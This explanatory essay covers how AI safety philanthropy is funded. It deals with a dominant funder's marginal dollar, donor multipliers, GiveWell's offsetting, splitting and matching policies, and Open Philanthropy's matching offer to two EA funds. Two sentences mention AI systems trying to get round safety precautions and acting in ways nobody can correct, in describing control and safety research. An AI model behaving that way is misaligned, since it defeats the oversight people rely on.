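# Philanthropic leverage in AI safety: can other donors multiply the effect of a dominant funder's money?

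## Who pays for AI safety work, and what a marginal dollar is

AI safety is the research, training and policy work that aims to prevent the worst harms advanced AI could cause. People in the field worry, for example, that someone could use AI to build a biological weapon, or that AI systems could act on their own in ways nobody can correct. AI companies do part of the work, and several governments run institutes for it. Much of the rest depends on philanthropic foundations, rich individuals and the advisers who help them decide where to give.

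Coefficient Giving, an adviser called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, directs more money to AI safety than all the other large philanthropic sources combined. Most of that money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Good Ventures, acting on Coefficient Giving's advice, is a *dominant funder*, meaning that it provides so much of the field's money that its choices determine much of what goes ahead. Other donors have to ask what an extra dollar adds when a far richer funder has already paid for much of the work that looked worth funding.

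### What the money buys

In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen, who lead Coefficient Giving, sort its grants into three categories: visibility, safeguards and capacity.

Visibility means knowing what AI systems can do, ideally before millions of people are using them. Funding for visibility often pays for tests. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) includes the example of Cybench, a benchmark of hacking skill that Percy Liang at Stanford built with a grant, and which evaluators now use to check frontier models before release. Funding for visibility also pays for public data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power and model performance, has a three-year renewal worth $68 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

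Funding for safeguards supports both technical research and policy work. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on "AI control", or ways of running an AI system safely even if it is trying to get round the precautions. They also approved $160 million, their largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that will do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Policy funding goes to think tanks and academic centres. For example, Open Philanthropy recorded a $6 million gift to the RAND Corporation, and RAND's president passed the money to its Technology and Security Policy Center.

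Capacity is people, and the places where they learn the work. The best-known case is MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with research mentors. It was a side project of some Stanford-affiliated students when Open Philanthropy made a first grant of $250,000 in 2019, as Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) recounts, and its first cohort had five fellows. It now takes around 100 at a time, and MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. (That is the programme's own figure, and some of those people would presumably have found their way into the field without it.)

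### How a grantmaker decides

Open Philanthropy first decides which problems to work on. According to Berger (2025), *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, it looks for causes that are important, neglected by others relative to their importance, and tractable, meaning that money can help make progress on them. Within a cause, staff look for projects themselves or publish a call for proposals. One such call, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, offered roughly $40 million over five months for needs ranging from paid access to AI models to seed money for a new organisation.

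A member of staff then investigates the proposal and recommends a sum. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs only one other person's active sign-off. In one case, staff took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Berger adds that grantmakers write down forecasts of what a grant will achieve and check them afterwards, which matters because the field has few other signs of progress.

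But a good project is worth funding only if it beats the other uses of the money. Coefficient Giving describes its approach as "marginalist", meaning that if an extra dollar would do more good in one fund than in another, it moves money towards the better one until the difference disappears. The terms that go with this approach are easiest to explain with invented numbers. Suppose a dominant funder has $40 million and five proposals, each for $10 million. Suppose also that it can score the good each one would do, which is a strong assumption.

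| Proposal | Cost | Units of good per $1M | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10M | 5 | Fund |
| B | $10M | 3 | Fund |
| C | $10M | 2 | Fund |
| D | $10M | 1 | Fund |
| E | $10M | 0.6 | Decline |

The *marginal dollar* is the last one the funder spends, on the least cost-effective grant it still makes. Here that grant is D, which produces 1 unit of good per million dollars. That rate is also the *funding bar*, the lowest cost-effectiveness at which the funder will still make a grant. The average dollar produces much more good, at 2.75 units per million, because A, B and C are well above the bar. Grantmakers call such grants *inframarginal*.

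Now a second donor has $1 million and finds a sixth project, F, which the dominant funder has declined for a reason unrelated to its merits. F does 3 units of good per million dollars. The *multiplier* is the good done by one dollar from another donor, divided by the good done by the dominant funder's marginal dollar, so here it is 3. If the donor had picked E instead, the multiplier would have been 0.6.

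F can use only a limited amount of money well. If that amount is $4 million and F already expects $1 million, its *funding gap* is $3 million, and the multiplier of 3 applies only to that $3 million.

This ratio compares the donor's gift with the funder's *worst* grant. A gift to F therefore has a multiplier of 3, even though it does only about 1.1 times as much good per dollar as the funder's average dollar. The ratio can also change without the donor doing anything. If the dominant funder had another $10 million, it would pay for E as well. Its marginal spending would then buy 0.6 units per $1 million, and the same gift to F would have a multiplier of 5.

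A gift to A, the best project on the list, may also achieve little, because A already has its $10 million. If the second donor adds a million, either A has no good use for it or the dominant funder gives A a million less and spends that million further down the list, perhaps on E. The effect of a gift depends on the *counterfactual*, what would have happened without it, so a gift to the best project may only increase funding for a mediocre one.

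Real grantmakers have no such table. GiveWell, which recommends charities mostly in global health, comes closest. It can state its bar as a number, which it last set at 8 times a fixed benchmark, because health charities have data from trials and death rates. In AI safety, the "units of good" are reductions in the chance of events that have never happened, so the ranking, and any claim that one grant is three times as good as another, rests on judgement.

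The bar is also less sharp in practice than in the example. Coefficient Giving says staff time now limits it more than money does, and it expects to keep turning down good proposals so it can concentrate on its most important bets. A project that would have cleared the bar can therefore go unfunded because nobody had time to investigate it. Coefficient Giving points out that recruiting a founder and building an organisation from nothing can produce grants far above the bar, but this work takes up staff time that would otherwise go into assessing grants near the bar.

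### How Good Ventures became the main funder

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007, and Tuna and Moskovitz started Good Ventures in 2011. The two organisations' partnership grew into Open Philanthropy, which launched in 2014 and began work on AI safety a year later. Hardly any other philanthropist was interested. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that he saw at least a 10% chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

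It was much less clear what to do about it. Berger and Oehlsen recall that staff could not tell whether tighter regulation would reduce the danger or only favour countries with lower safety standards. So they paid for academic research, new institutes and training, and funded people who disagreed with one another. The funder became dominant simply because it brought a very large fortune early to a nearly empty field, which it had chosen partly because it was so empty.

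Good Ventures and its adviser, Open Philanthropy, are separate organisations. Berger writes that Open Philanthropy kept its independence largely because it had always meant to work for many donors one day. Good Ventures can turn down its recommendations, and in 2024 it withdrew from several kinds of work altogether. That same year, Good Ventures' giving was approaching the pace its founders need to spend their fortune within their lifetimes, and Open Philanthropy began to seek other donors in earnest. Across all causes, those donors supplied about 15% of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024 and roughly a fifth in 2025 (over $200 million of just over $1 billion).

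AI safety spending, meanwhile, rose sharply. Berger conceded that the roughly $50 million committed to technical research in 2024 was too little, and blamed slow hiring and a failure to notice how much more useful such research had become. For technical work, security and field-building together, Coefficient Giving reports committing $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and being on pace to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

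### The other funders, and how concentrated the money is

The next largest source in 2025 was Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018. Longview is also mainly an adviser. It designs giving strategies for people who give at least $1 million a year, and runs some of its own funds. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which the former BlackRock portfolio manager JueYan Zhang started in 2023, pools money from several donors and specialises in gaps that need filling quickly. It has made more than 150 grants with about one full-time employee.

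The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began in 2019 with money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and relies on part-time recommenders to allocate it. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit also founded in 2019, focuses on misuse of AI, the welfare of AI systems, and cooperation between them. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, funds academic research. Most of its AI money goes to making AI useful or more capable, and a smaller share goes to safety. The OpenAI Foundation, a newcomer whose wealth is a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025.

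Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running list for applicants and donors, gives amounts for these funders. Manifund is a platform where people post funding proposals in public. These are the bulletin's figures as of 1 November 2026, with shares calculated from them.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 72% | $1B | 54% |
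| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250M | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | 11% | $200M | 11% |
| Macroscopic | $30M | 5% | $100M | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | $100M | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 6% | $64M | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0% | $45M | 2% |
| AISTOF | about $15M | 3% | $40M | 2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | 2% | $20M | 1% |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | 0% | $11M | 1% |
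| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | – | about $10M | 1% |
| Manifund | $6M | 1% | $8M | under 1% |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | under 1% | $4M | under 1% |
| **Total listed** | **$566M** | | **$1.85B** | |

In 2025, Coefficient Giving moved nearly seven times as much as Longview and 2.6 times as much as every other listed funder combined. For 2026, its share falls to a little over half even though its own giving more than doubles, because the other funders' total rises from $157 million to about $850 million. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for the largest part of that increase. Most of the other large funders are established ones, and the summer edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) remarks that AI's rising prominence had not yet brought in much money from people new to the cause. Several of the smaller funders serve a different market. For example, BlueDot Impact, a training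 organisation, had made 1,181 "rapid grants" by November, averaging about $3,000 each.

The percentages seem reliable as a broad picture, but not to the second digit. Manifund calls many of its entries best guesses. The summer edition put Longview's 2026 figure at about $350 million by doubling half a year's growth in a total on Longview's website. The November edition uses $200 million, from hiring material that Longview has since taken down. Using the higher figure lowers Coefficient Giving's share for 2026 to half. Leaving out the OpenAI Foundation, which by November had still published no list of its AI grants, raises the share to 62%.

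Some of the money appears twice in the table. Coefficient Giving made a three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot, which makes grants itself, and AISTOF passes part of its money through Manifund. Moskovitz also funds the field through other routes. He is providing $29 million of the $63 million in SFF's main 2026 round, and has pledged about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new scheme in which evaluators advise several donors at once. The couple's influence is therefore a little wider than the top row of the table shows. But Coefficient Giving's totals may include gifts from the other donors it advises.

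The table leaves out some funding. Manifund took its 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving from public grant lists, which omit some grants, including $160 million for Resolution and $70 million for Redwood. Most government and company money is also missing. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, runs a £27 million Alignment Project with contributions from companies and foundations. General-purpose foundations occasionally make relevant grants too. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page lists $300,000 for dialogues between AI scientists in 2025.

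The funders also differ in what they count as "AI safety" and as "given". The $409 million for Coefficient Giving includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Using Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million, its 2025 share is 69%. A commitment may also cover several years, so safety organisations won't necessarily spend all the money committed in 2026 that year. The $68 million for Epoch AI is a 2026 decision, but Epoch AI's *Funders* page shows $22.7 million of general support arriving in October 2026. That is almost exactly a third, and looks like the first of three yearly payments.

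The field-wide share also obscures differences among recipients. FAR.AI, a research group, raised over $30 million in commitments in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and others, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The imbalance has been steeper in AI governance, where Open Philanthropy noted that each of the other philanthropists interested in its recommendations gave far less per year than it did.

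In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025), Coefficient Giving claimed that it can typically point outside donors to grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. It gave four reasons: Good Ventures passes over some outstanding projects, many organisations need a wider mix of funders, independent donors can correct a concentrated field's blind spots, and the field has too little money overall.

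## How a large funder responds when someone else gives: offsetting, splitting and matching

Whether an outside donor's dollar goes 2 to 5 times as far depends partly on whether Good Ventures then gives the same organisation less. GiveWell faced this problem in global health a decade ago, when it advised both Good Ventures and many individual donors about the same few charities.

GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) illustrates the problem with two invented donors. Alice and Bob both want to fill a charity's funding gap, and either would pay for all of it. If Alice learns that Bob plans to give, she can spend her money on something else, because Bob will fill the gap without her. The same is true for Bob if he learns of Alice's plans. Each therefore gains by keeping quiet and waiting for the other to pay. GiveWell's ideal solution is for them to be honest with each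 other and each pay half.

A dominant funder can easily win this waiting game. In 2014 Good Ventures was giving a bit more than all of GiveWell's individual donors combined. If it had waited until they had finished and then topped up each charity to GiveWell's target, every charity would have ended up with the same amount whatever the individuals chose. Their choices would only have changed how Good Ventures divided its own money. So Good Ventures announced its grants before the main giving season began. GiveWell also avoided publishing frequent updates on how much each charity had raised, since each gift might then lead another donor to give less. It would make an announcement only when a charity looked certain to raise as much as it could use well.

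One donor that year had already told GiveWell that they planned to give $1 million to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), which treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI could use at most $6.3 million well, while the donor put the figure at $8.3 million. If GiveWell had fully accounted for the planned gift, it would have asked other donors for $1 million less, and SCI would have ended up with about $6.3 million, the same as without the gift. If the donor had kept quiet and given at the end of the season, SCI would have ended up with about $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target midway between these two totals, at $6.8 million, and the donor agreed that this was fair. Half of the gift therefore added to SCI's income, and the rest replaced money from other donors.

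David Barry, a reader of GiveWell's blog, worked out some alternatives to GiveWell's midpoint. One averaged the two sides' preferred totals, weighted by how much money each side was bringing. But a donor who wanted a total of $25 million could then raise the target by $4.35 million with a gift of only $1 million. GiveWell's midpoint avoids this problem because it starts from what the donor could have achieved by saying nothing, which doesn't depend on how large a total they ask for.

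### Three policies for Good Ventures

GiveWell couldn't negotiate privately with every individual who used its recommendations, so it needed a general policy. Its *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compares three possible policies.

The first is *offsetting*, which GiveWell calls "funging" (from "fungible"). Good Ventures would wait until about February and then fill whatever gaps remained. The charities would get everything they needed, and Good Ventures would spend no more than necessary in the short run. But individuals' gifts would only reduce what Good Ventures spent, so individuals would have a reason to stop giving. GiveWell suspected that most of them wouldn't notice this, but it rejected the policy because it didn't want its advice to appeal only to people who misunderstood it.

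Under *matching*, Good Ventures would give $1 for every $1 that GiveWell tracked from individuals. This gives individuals a stronger reason to donate, but Good Ventures loses control of its money, because it also gives too little or favours the wrong charity whenever they do. It had already offered to match up to $5 million in gifts to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households. GiveWell's *Good Ventures matching gift to GiveDirectly and grants to top charities* (2013) reports that GiveWell staff disagreed about that offer, partly because the money might do more good in a later grant.

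Under *splitting*, Good Ventures commits to a fixed share of each funding gap and pays it whatever anyone else does. An individual's dollar then neither attracts Good Ventures' money nor drives it away. GiveWell added the condition that Good Ventures must not set its share by forecasting what individuals will give, because that would bring offsetting back. But some good work may go unfunded if individuals don't pay for the rest.

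GiveWell chose splitting for 2015, but made an exception for the most valuable work. The funding gaps it thought had to be filled came to $24.9 million. It also added up a wider set of gaps that were well suited to individual donors and clearly a better use of money than cash transfers. Good Ventures would give the greater of $24.9 million and half of the wider total. Half of the wider total was about $44.4 million, so GiveWell recommended that amount. The money went to the most valuable gaps first.

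Appearances were part of the reason for the 50% figure. GiveWell thought it reasonable for one large, committed donor to give as much as everyone else combined, and nobody would suspect that such a round number hid a forecast. When a reader asked whether his gift would displace Good Ventures' money, GiveWell answered that Good Ventures had already announced its grants and gaps remained, so a donation that year would increase total funding by its full amount.

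Good Ventures dropped the rule in 2016 and began setting its budget for GiveWell's charities according to its other priorities rather than the size of the charities' funding gaps. In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that he was no longer confident that those charities were better than what Good Ventures could fund later. He compared them with the "last dollar", the final dollar Good Ventures will spend from its current fortune.

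Karnofsky's illustration used four possibilities, each with an independent 10% chance of making the last dollar five times as good as a gift to GiveWell's charities. One was that a cause such as AI risk might turn out to have room for billions of dollars. The chance that at least one of the four comes true is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Even if the last dollar were worthless in every other case, it would be worth on average 0.34 × 5, or about 1.7, times as much as a gift to the charities. He recommended giving the charities $50 million anyway, largely because he didn't want to cut a grant sharply based on a view he might soon change.

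He kept splitting as the default for the hardest coordination problems. But he regretted spending so much of the year on coordination, because he thought the value of the last dollar was the more important question.

### What a gift is worth after the funder has responded

A simple formula combines the two questions that Karnofsky was weighing. It is only an illustration and doesn't come from GiveWell or any other funder. Suppose an outside donor gives $1 to a project:

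- *r* is the change in the dominant funder's grant to that project. It is −1 if the funder withdraws a full dollar, 0 if the funder doesn't react, and 1 if the funder adds a dollar.
- *v* is the value of a dollar at the project, compared with the funder's marginal dollar. If *v* is 2, the project does twice as much good per dollar.

The project gains 1 + *r* dollars, each worth *v*. The funder has *r* dollars less to spend elsewhere, each worth 1. (If *r* is negative, the funder has more to spend elsewhere.) The multiplier is therefore:

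**multiplier = (1 + *r*)*v* − *r***

| Funder's response | *r* | Multiplier if *v* = 1 | Multiplier if *v* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full offsetting | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| No response, as splitting intends | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Match of $1 per dollar | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Match of $2 per dollar | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Full offsetting always gives a multiplier of 1, however good the project is, because the donor's dollar frees a dollar that the funder then spends at its own margin. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has done consulting work for GiveWell, made much the same point in a comment on GiveWell's 2013 post. He argued that if Good Ventures has billions of dollars, it will do almost the same with an extra $10,000, so a donor can think of the gift as joining that pool. The formula counts the value of the freed money, unlike a common shortcut that values displaced resources at zero, which Hoffman criticises in *GiveWell: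 a case study in effective altruism*.

Matching gains nothing when *v* is 1, because it only moves the funder's money between two equally good uses. It can also do harm: if *v* is 0.5, a one-for-one match gives a multiplier of 0. The donor's dollar does half a unit of good, but the matching dollar loses half a unit because it is taken from something twice as useful. The formula can also be written as 1 + (1 + *r*)(*v* − 1), so a match increases the effect of the donor's choice, whether the choice is good or bad.

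A multiplier of 5, the top of Coefficient Giving's range, could come from a project five times as good as the marginal grant if the funder doesn't react, or from a project twice as good with a match of $3 per dollar. But if other donors withdrew half of each gift's value, as in the SCI compromise, and gave that money to marginal projects instead, the project would have to be nine times as good.

The formula assumes that the funder's total budget is fixed. If the funder would otherwise have spent the matching money on itself, no other grants lose funding, and a one-for-one match gives a multiplier of 2 even when *v* is 1. But for founders who plan to give away nearly everything, matching money mostly comes out of other grants, perhaps years later.

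The formula also assumes that *v* stays constant, which is reasonable only if the gift and any match are small compared with the funding gap. And it assumes that the donor and the funder agree about what does good. The SCI donor valued SCI more highly than GiveWell did, so they would have lost out if their gift had merely replaced other funding for SCI. A donor who thought the funder's other grants were useless would get nothing from a fully offset gift.

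GiveWell was later unusually frank with its donors about offsetting. In 2021 it expected to raise more money than it could spend well, and to carry over about $110 million into 2022. It planned to pay out individuals' gifts as usual and hold back some of Open Philanthropy's money (GiveWell 2021). Once the best funding gaps were full, an extra gift would therefore lead GiveWell to hold back more of Open Philanthropy's money, which it expected to finish spending in 2023 or later. Donors couldn't avoid this by secretly giving directly to a charity, because GiveWell asks charities for their accounts.

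A donor could still fund work that GiveWell had declined. GiveWell wouldn't offset that gift, but it had declined the work because it seemed less cost-effective. If a funder and a donor agree about a project's value and the funder still isn't paying for it, the most likely explanation is that the project isn't very good. A donor hoping for a large multiplier needs another explanation for why the funder hasn't supported it. GiveWell also said that extra gifts could lead it to hire more researchers or lower its bar for funding, so their effect on the pool wasn't only a delay.

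### The theorem behind full offsetting

Economists have studied a simpler version of this problem since the 1980s. A public good is something that everyone benefits from regardless of who paid, such as cleaner air or a safety technique that any AI company can copy. *The private provision of a public good is independent of the distribution of income* (Warr, 1983) showed that if several people voluntarily pay for one public good, moving income between them doesn't change the total they provide, even if some of them care about it much more than others.

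Suppose Alice and Bob each have $100 and give $20 to the same cause, leaving each with $80 to live on. Then $5 of Alice's income goes to Bob instead. If Alice cuts her gift to $15 and Bob raises his to $25, the cause still gets $40 and both still have $80. Neither has a reason to do anything else. Alice is $5 poorer, but Bob is giving $5 more to a cause she wants funded, so she has the same options as before.

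Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, give a general proof. In slightly simplified form, let *G* be the total that everyone gives, *wᵢ* the income of person *i*, and *gᵢ* that person's gift. Each contributor benefits from what the others give, so they choose as though their income were *wᵢ* + (*G* − *gᵢ*). Assume that people want more of the public good as this sum rises. Each value of *G* then corresponds to exactly one value of the sum, which we can call *hᵢ*(*G*):

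*wᵢ* + *G* − *gᵢ* = *hᵢ*(*G*)

Adding this up over all *n* contributors, and writing *W* for their combined income, gives:

*W* + (*n* − 1)*G* = the sum of all the *hᵢ*(*G*)

Individual incomes have disappeared from the equation. The total *G* depends on *W*, so moving money from one contributor to another has no effect.

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, generalized the result and showed its limits. A small transfer between contributors leaves total giving unchanged, but a large one can change who contributes, and therefore the total. In the example, Alice gives only $20, so she couldn't fully offset a $30 loss by cutting her gift.

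The same reasoning predicts how a funder will respond to someone else's donation. If the money goes to an organisation that the funder already supports, the funder can act as though its own budget had grown by the same amount. If it would put 2 cents of an extra dollar into that organisation, it will cut its grant by 98 cents for each dollar donated, so *r* is −0.98. If it has been funding the organisation up to the point where another dollar would do as much good elsewhere, *v* is 1, and the multiplier is 1 however the funder responds.

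So a multiplier above 1 requires some departure from these assumptions, and AI safety departs from them in several ways. Good Ventures gives nothing to some organisations, so it has no grant to cut when another donor supports them. Shulman wrote in his 2013 comment that a gift might do more than join the pool if something prevented Good Ventures from giving, such as tax rules, public relations, or GiveWell's reluctance to take too much of its operating budget from one donor.

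AI safety is also a collection of many public goods, and donors disagree about which ones matter most, so moving money from a donor who funds technical research to one who funds policy work will change what gets done. Donors also don't know everything about each other. Barbieri and Malueg found that when contributors have private information, a gift can reduce other people's giving by the same amount, by less, or by more.

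The theorem also assumes that money from different sources is interchangeable, which is doubtful for an organisation that needs to look independent.

The economic model also differs on matching. In that model, people choose between giving and spending on themselves, and they give too little because they ignore the benefit of their gifts to everyone else. Faias and colleagues report a 2019 result by Liu that if everyone is already contributing, small matching grants always leave some people better off and nobody worse off. This is consistent with the table above, because Liu's gain comes from money people would otherwise have spent on themselves, and the formula rules this out by fixing the funder's budget.

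Faias and colleagues also describe Andreoni's 1988 finding that when there are many possible contributors, only the richest contributes. The others benefit from that person's gifts and keep their money. This situation looks quite like AI safety in its early years.

Some laboratory evidence supports the theorem. *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* tested it by unexpectedly moving income between members of a group. The total that groups gave didn't change, as Warr predicted, but individuals adjusted their gifts by less than the theory predicts. Real funders may also offset less than fully, if only because they are slow to revise their plans.

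### Unfilled gaps that carry over

GiveWell intended splitting to keep *r* at zero. Shulman objected that this works only within a single year, because gaps that nobody fills one year can reappear the next.

Suppose a charity has a $10 million gap, and a funder commits to filling half of the remaining gap each year. It gives $5 million, leaving $5 million. An outside donor then gives $1 million, leaving $4 million. If that need carries over and nothing else changes, the funder will give $2 million the next year instead of $2.5 million, and $1 million the year after instead of $1.25 million. Three years after the outside gift, the funder will have saved $875,000, and the charity will have received only $125,000 more than it would have without the gift, an eighth of what the donor gave.

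Some gaps would disappear before the funder reached them, so a gift that fills one in time adds to the total permanently. If a fraction *d* of the unfilled gap disappears each year, the share of a gift that survives offsetting in the long run is 2*d*/(1 + *d*). A $100 gift eventually adds about $18 if *d* is 10%, $40 if it is 25%, and about $67 if it is 50%. For a project with a *v* of 2, the apparent multiplier of 2 falls to 1.18, 1.4 and 1.67 respectively.

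GiveWell had already conceded in 2014 that a gift might lower Good Ventures' grant the following year, but it called the connection "very indirect and rough" because circumstances change a lot from year to year and it usually recommends round numbers. It also thought some offsetting over longer periods was acceptable.

If a funder rounds its grants to the nearest million, most small gifts won't change the grant, but occasionally one will lower it by a whole million, so the average effect is about the same as without rounding. A better reply to the offsetting argument is that early money can help a growing organisation expand, which makes its funding gap larger the next year and may increase the funder's grant. Shulman agreed, and treated this as one of the factors that determine the rate *d*.

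He also suggested that the funder could fix this by taking its share only of *new* gaps each year, or by estimating how much offsetting has occurred and compensating for it, perhaps with matching money. But either fix would give the funder less control over how much each charity gets.

Funding opportunities in AI safety probably expire sooner than those in bed-net distribution. A researcher who can't find a grant this spring may have taken a job at an AI company by the autumn, and a policy paper may be useless after the vote. That would weaken Shulman's objection here, and multi-year grants weaken it further. For example, unless the terms of Epoch AI's three-year grant allow reductions, Coefficient Giving would have to wait until renewal to offset another donor's gift to Epoch.

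### The case for filling gaps completely

Ben Hoffman, a blogger who wrote a long series on the 2015 decision, thought GiveWell shouldn't have left gaps open at all. He begins *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* by asking why Good Ventures funded GiveWell's charities if its own last dollar would do more good than a gift to them, and why it didn't pay for everything they could use if the charities were better.

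Karnofsky replied that in 2015 he and his colleagues had thought, with very low confidence, that Good Ventures' last dollar would do slightly less good than a dollar given to the charities. They fully funded whatever looked much better than the last dollar. Fully funding the rest would have let Good Ventures' own money do slightly more good, but the individual donors it displaced would have given to something less effective. Karnofsky and his colleagues guessed that the loss would be larger than the gain. They also had little time to decide, and they worried that a promise to fill every gap would be hard to take back.

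Hoffman also thought the policy treated other donors as opponents without cause. He argued that Good Ventures was so much richer that its fair share would be more than 80%. Karnofsky denied that the policy was hostile. He was trying to approximate the agreement that all the individual donors would have reached with him in a friendly conversation, had one been possible. He expected individual giving to grow, and thought 50% was plausible for the long run. A share based on current giving would also reward people for giving less, since Good Ventures would then cover more. Such a share would be unstable too. In AI safety, it would have had to fall by 18 percentage points between 2025 and 2026, on Manifund's figures.

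Hoffman's most serious charge was that partial funding misled people. Donors could see that Good Ventures backed the charities and that the charities were short of money. Hoffman argued that they would naturally conclude that even a multibillion-dollar foundation couldn't afford to fund the charities fully. He suggested offering refunds to anyone who felt misled. Karnofsky answered that GiveWell had openly explained why the gaps existed, and that the basic message to donors, that giving would get more people bed nets, was about as accurate as a simple message could be. He thought the refunds would take a lot of time and be mostly symbolic.

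Karnofsky's defence is convincing for the year in question, since Good Ventures had fixed its grants and the gaps were real, but less convincing over several years. If the gaps carried over, as Shulman suggested, Good Ventures might have paid for some of those bed nets later.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what displaced donors do with their money. In a comment on GiveWell's 2015 post, Maxwell Fritz wanted Good Ventures to fill the best gaps completely and GiveWell to give the public a different list, even if it was harder to promote. That would work well if individual donors followed the new recommendations. Karnofsky guessed that many of them wouldn't do anything nearly as useful.

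His guess may not carry over to AI safety. If Coefficient Giving fills a gap that Longview or the Survival and Flourishing Fund had been considering, those funders will probably spend the money on another safety project, so displacing them does less harm. There are also few enough large funders that they can talk to each other directly, and GiveWell thought that major donors in that position would often agree on a fair split. It proposed splitting by a fixed rule for the many small donors it couldn't negotiate with. People who haven't yet given to AI safety are in a similar position, because nobody can bargain with them in advance. They also have little reason to start giving if the field looks fully funded.

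## Whether matching offers and lead gifts bring in new money

A matching offer can raise an organisation's income in two ways. It can release money that the matching funder would otherwise have kept or given elsewhere, and it can persuade other people to give more than they would have. Either can happen without the other. If a match is certain to be filled, no single gift releases any of the funder's money, though the offer may still have attracted donors. A match that does depend on other people's gifts may not persuade anyone to give more.

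A *lead gift* is a large donation that a charity announces at the start of a campaign and keeps whether or not anyone else gives, so it can bring in new money only by persuading other donors.

### Open Philanthropy's match for two funds

In August 2023 Open Philanthropy stopped making fixed grants to two funds run by EA Funds and offered to match donations to them instead. (EA, or effective altruism, is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited time and money.) The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) paid for small projects, mostly to reduce catastrophic risks from AI and biotechnology. The EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) supported groups, podcasts and other projects that help the movement grow. According to Linch (2023), one of LTFF's managers, Open Philanthropy had supplied 40% of LTFF's funding in 2022 and 84% of EAIF's. The chairs of both funds also worked at Open Philanthropy.

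Open Philanthropy and the two funds both wanted more distance from each other. Open Philanthropy offered to give $2 for every $1 that others donated over six months, up to $3.5 million per fund, so each fund needed $1.75 million in donations to claim the full amount. It wouldn't match donors who gave the two funds more than $5 million a year between them, or who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to effective altruism and the reduction of existential risk. Claire Zabel, the Open Philanthropy officer responsible, thought that matching these donors could make the funds more dependent on the existing major donors. The offer therefore gave extra leverage to small and mid-sized donors, but not to anyone rich enough to become a second main funder.

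| | LTFF | EAIF |
|---|---|---|
| Donations expected over six months, on past trends | $720,000 | $402,000 |
| Fundraising target | $2.7M | $1.7M |
| Donated or firmly promised by 13 September | about $1.1M | about $500,000 |
| Open Philanthropy match claimed by 21 December | $3.5M (all of it) | $1.3M |
| Donations implied by that match | at least $1.75M | about $650,000 |

With more than a month still to go, LTFF had received at least $1 million more than the forecast, and EAIF about $250,000 more.

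It's hard to tell how much of this the match caused. The funds launched a public appeal at about the same time and said they were unusually short of money. Oliver Habryka, another LTFF manager, urged donors to give immediately instead of in December, so some donors may only have given sooner than they otherwise would have. The separation from Open Philanthropy could also have encouraged donations. One long-standing donor wrote in a comment on the announcement that they had thought of the two funds as a "slush fund" for Open Philanthropy and its friends, and hoped the change would improve the grants.

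The new arrangement also made more work for a tiny organisation. Caleb Parikh, its only full-time employee, estimated that EA Funds spent about 100 times as long assessing grants as raising money, and thought it should spend more time fundraising. It was considering hiring the equivalent of 0.5 to 1.5 full-time staff for fundraising and other duties. Open Philanthropy had also been paying all the operating costs, about $700,000 a year, and Parikh wasn't sure who would pay them next. Linch thought each fund's donors should contribute $200,000 over the six months. For EAIF, that would have been nearly a third of what donors had given by December.

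### What would have happened without the match

The recipients' alternative to the match was a fixed grant. If Open Philanthropy's 2022 shares applied to what the funds paid out that year ($12 million from LTFF and $13 million from EAIF), it was giving LTFF about $4.8 million a year and EAIF about $10.9 million. LTFF got more from the match in four months than it would have got in six at the old rate. EAIF got $1.3 million, compared with about $3.6 million for four months at the old rate. Open Philanthropy might have cut its grants anyway, so these figures are only a rough guide. But they show that a generous-looking match can leave a recipient with less money than before.

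The match probably brought very little new money into the field as a whole. Zabel said the money would otherwise have gone to other grants in Open Philanthropy's longtermist portfolio, the part of its giving that included AI safety. The match's value therefore depended on whether LTFF and EAIF would spend the money better.

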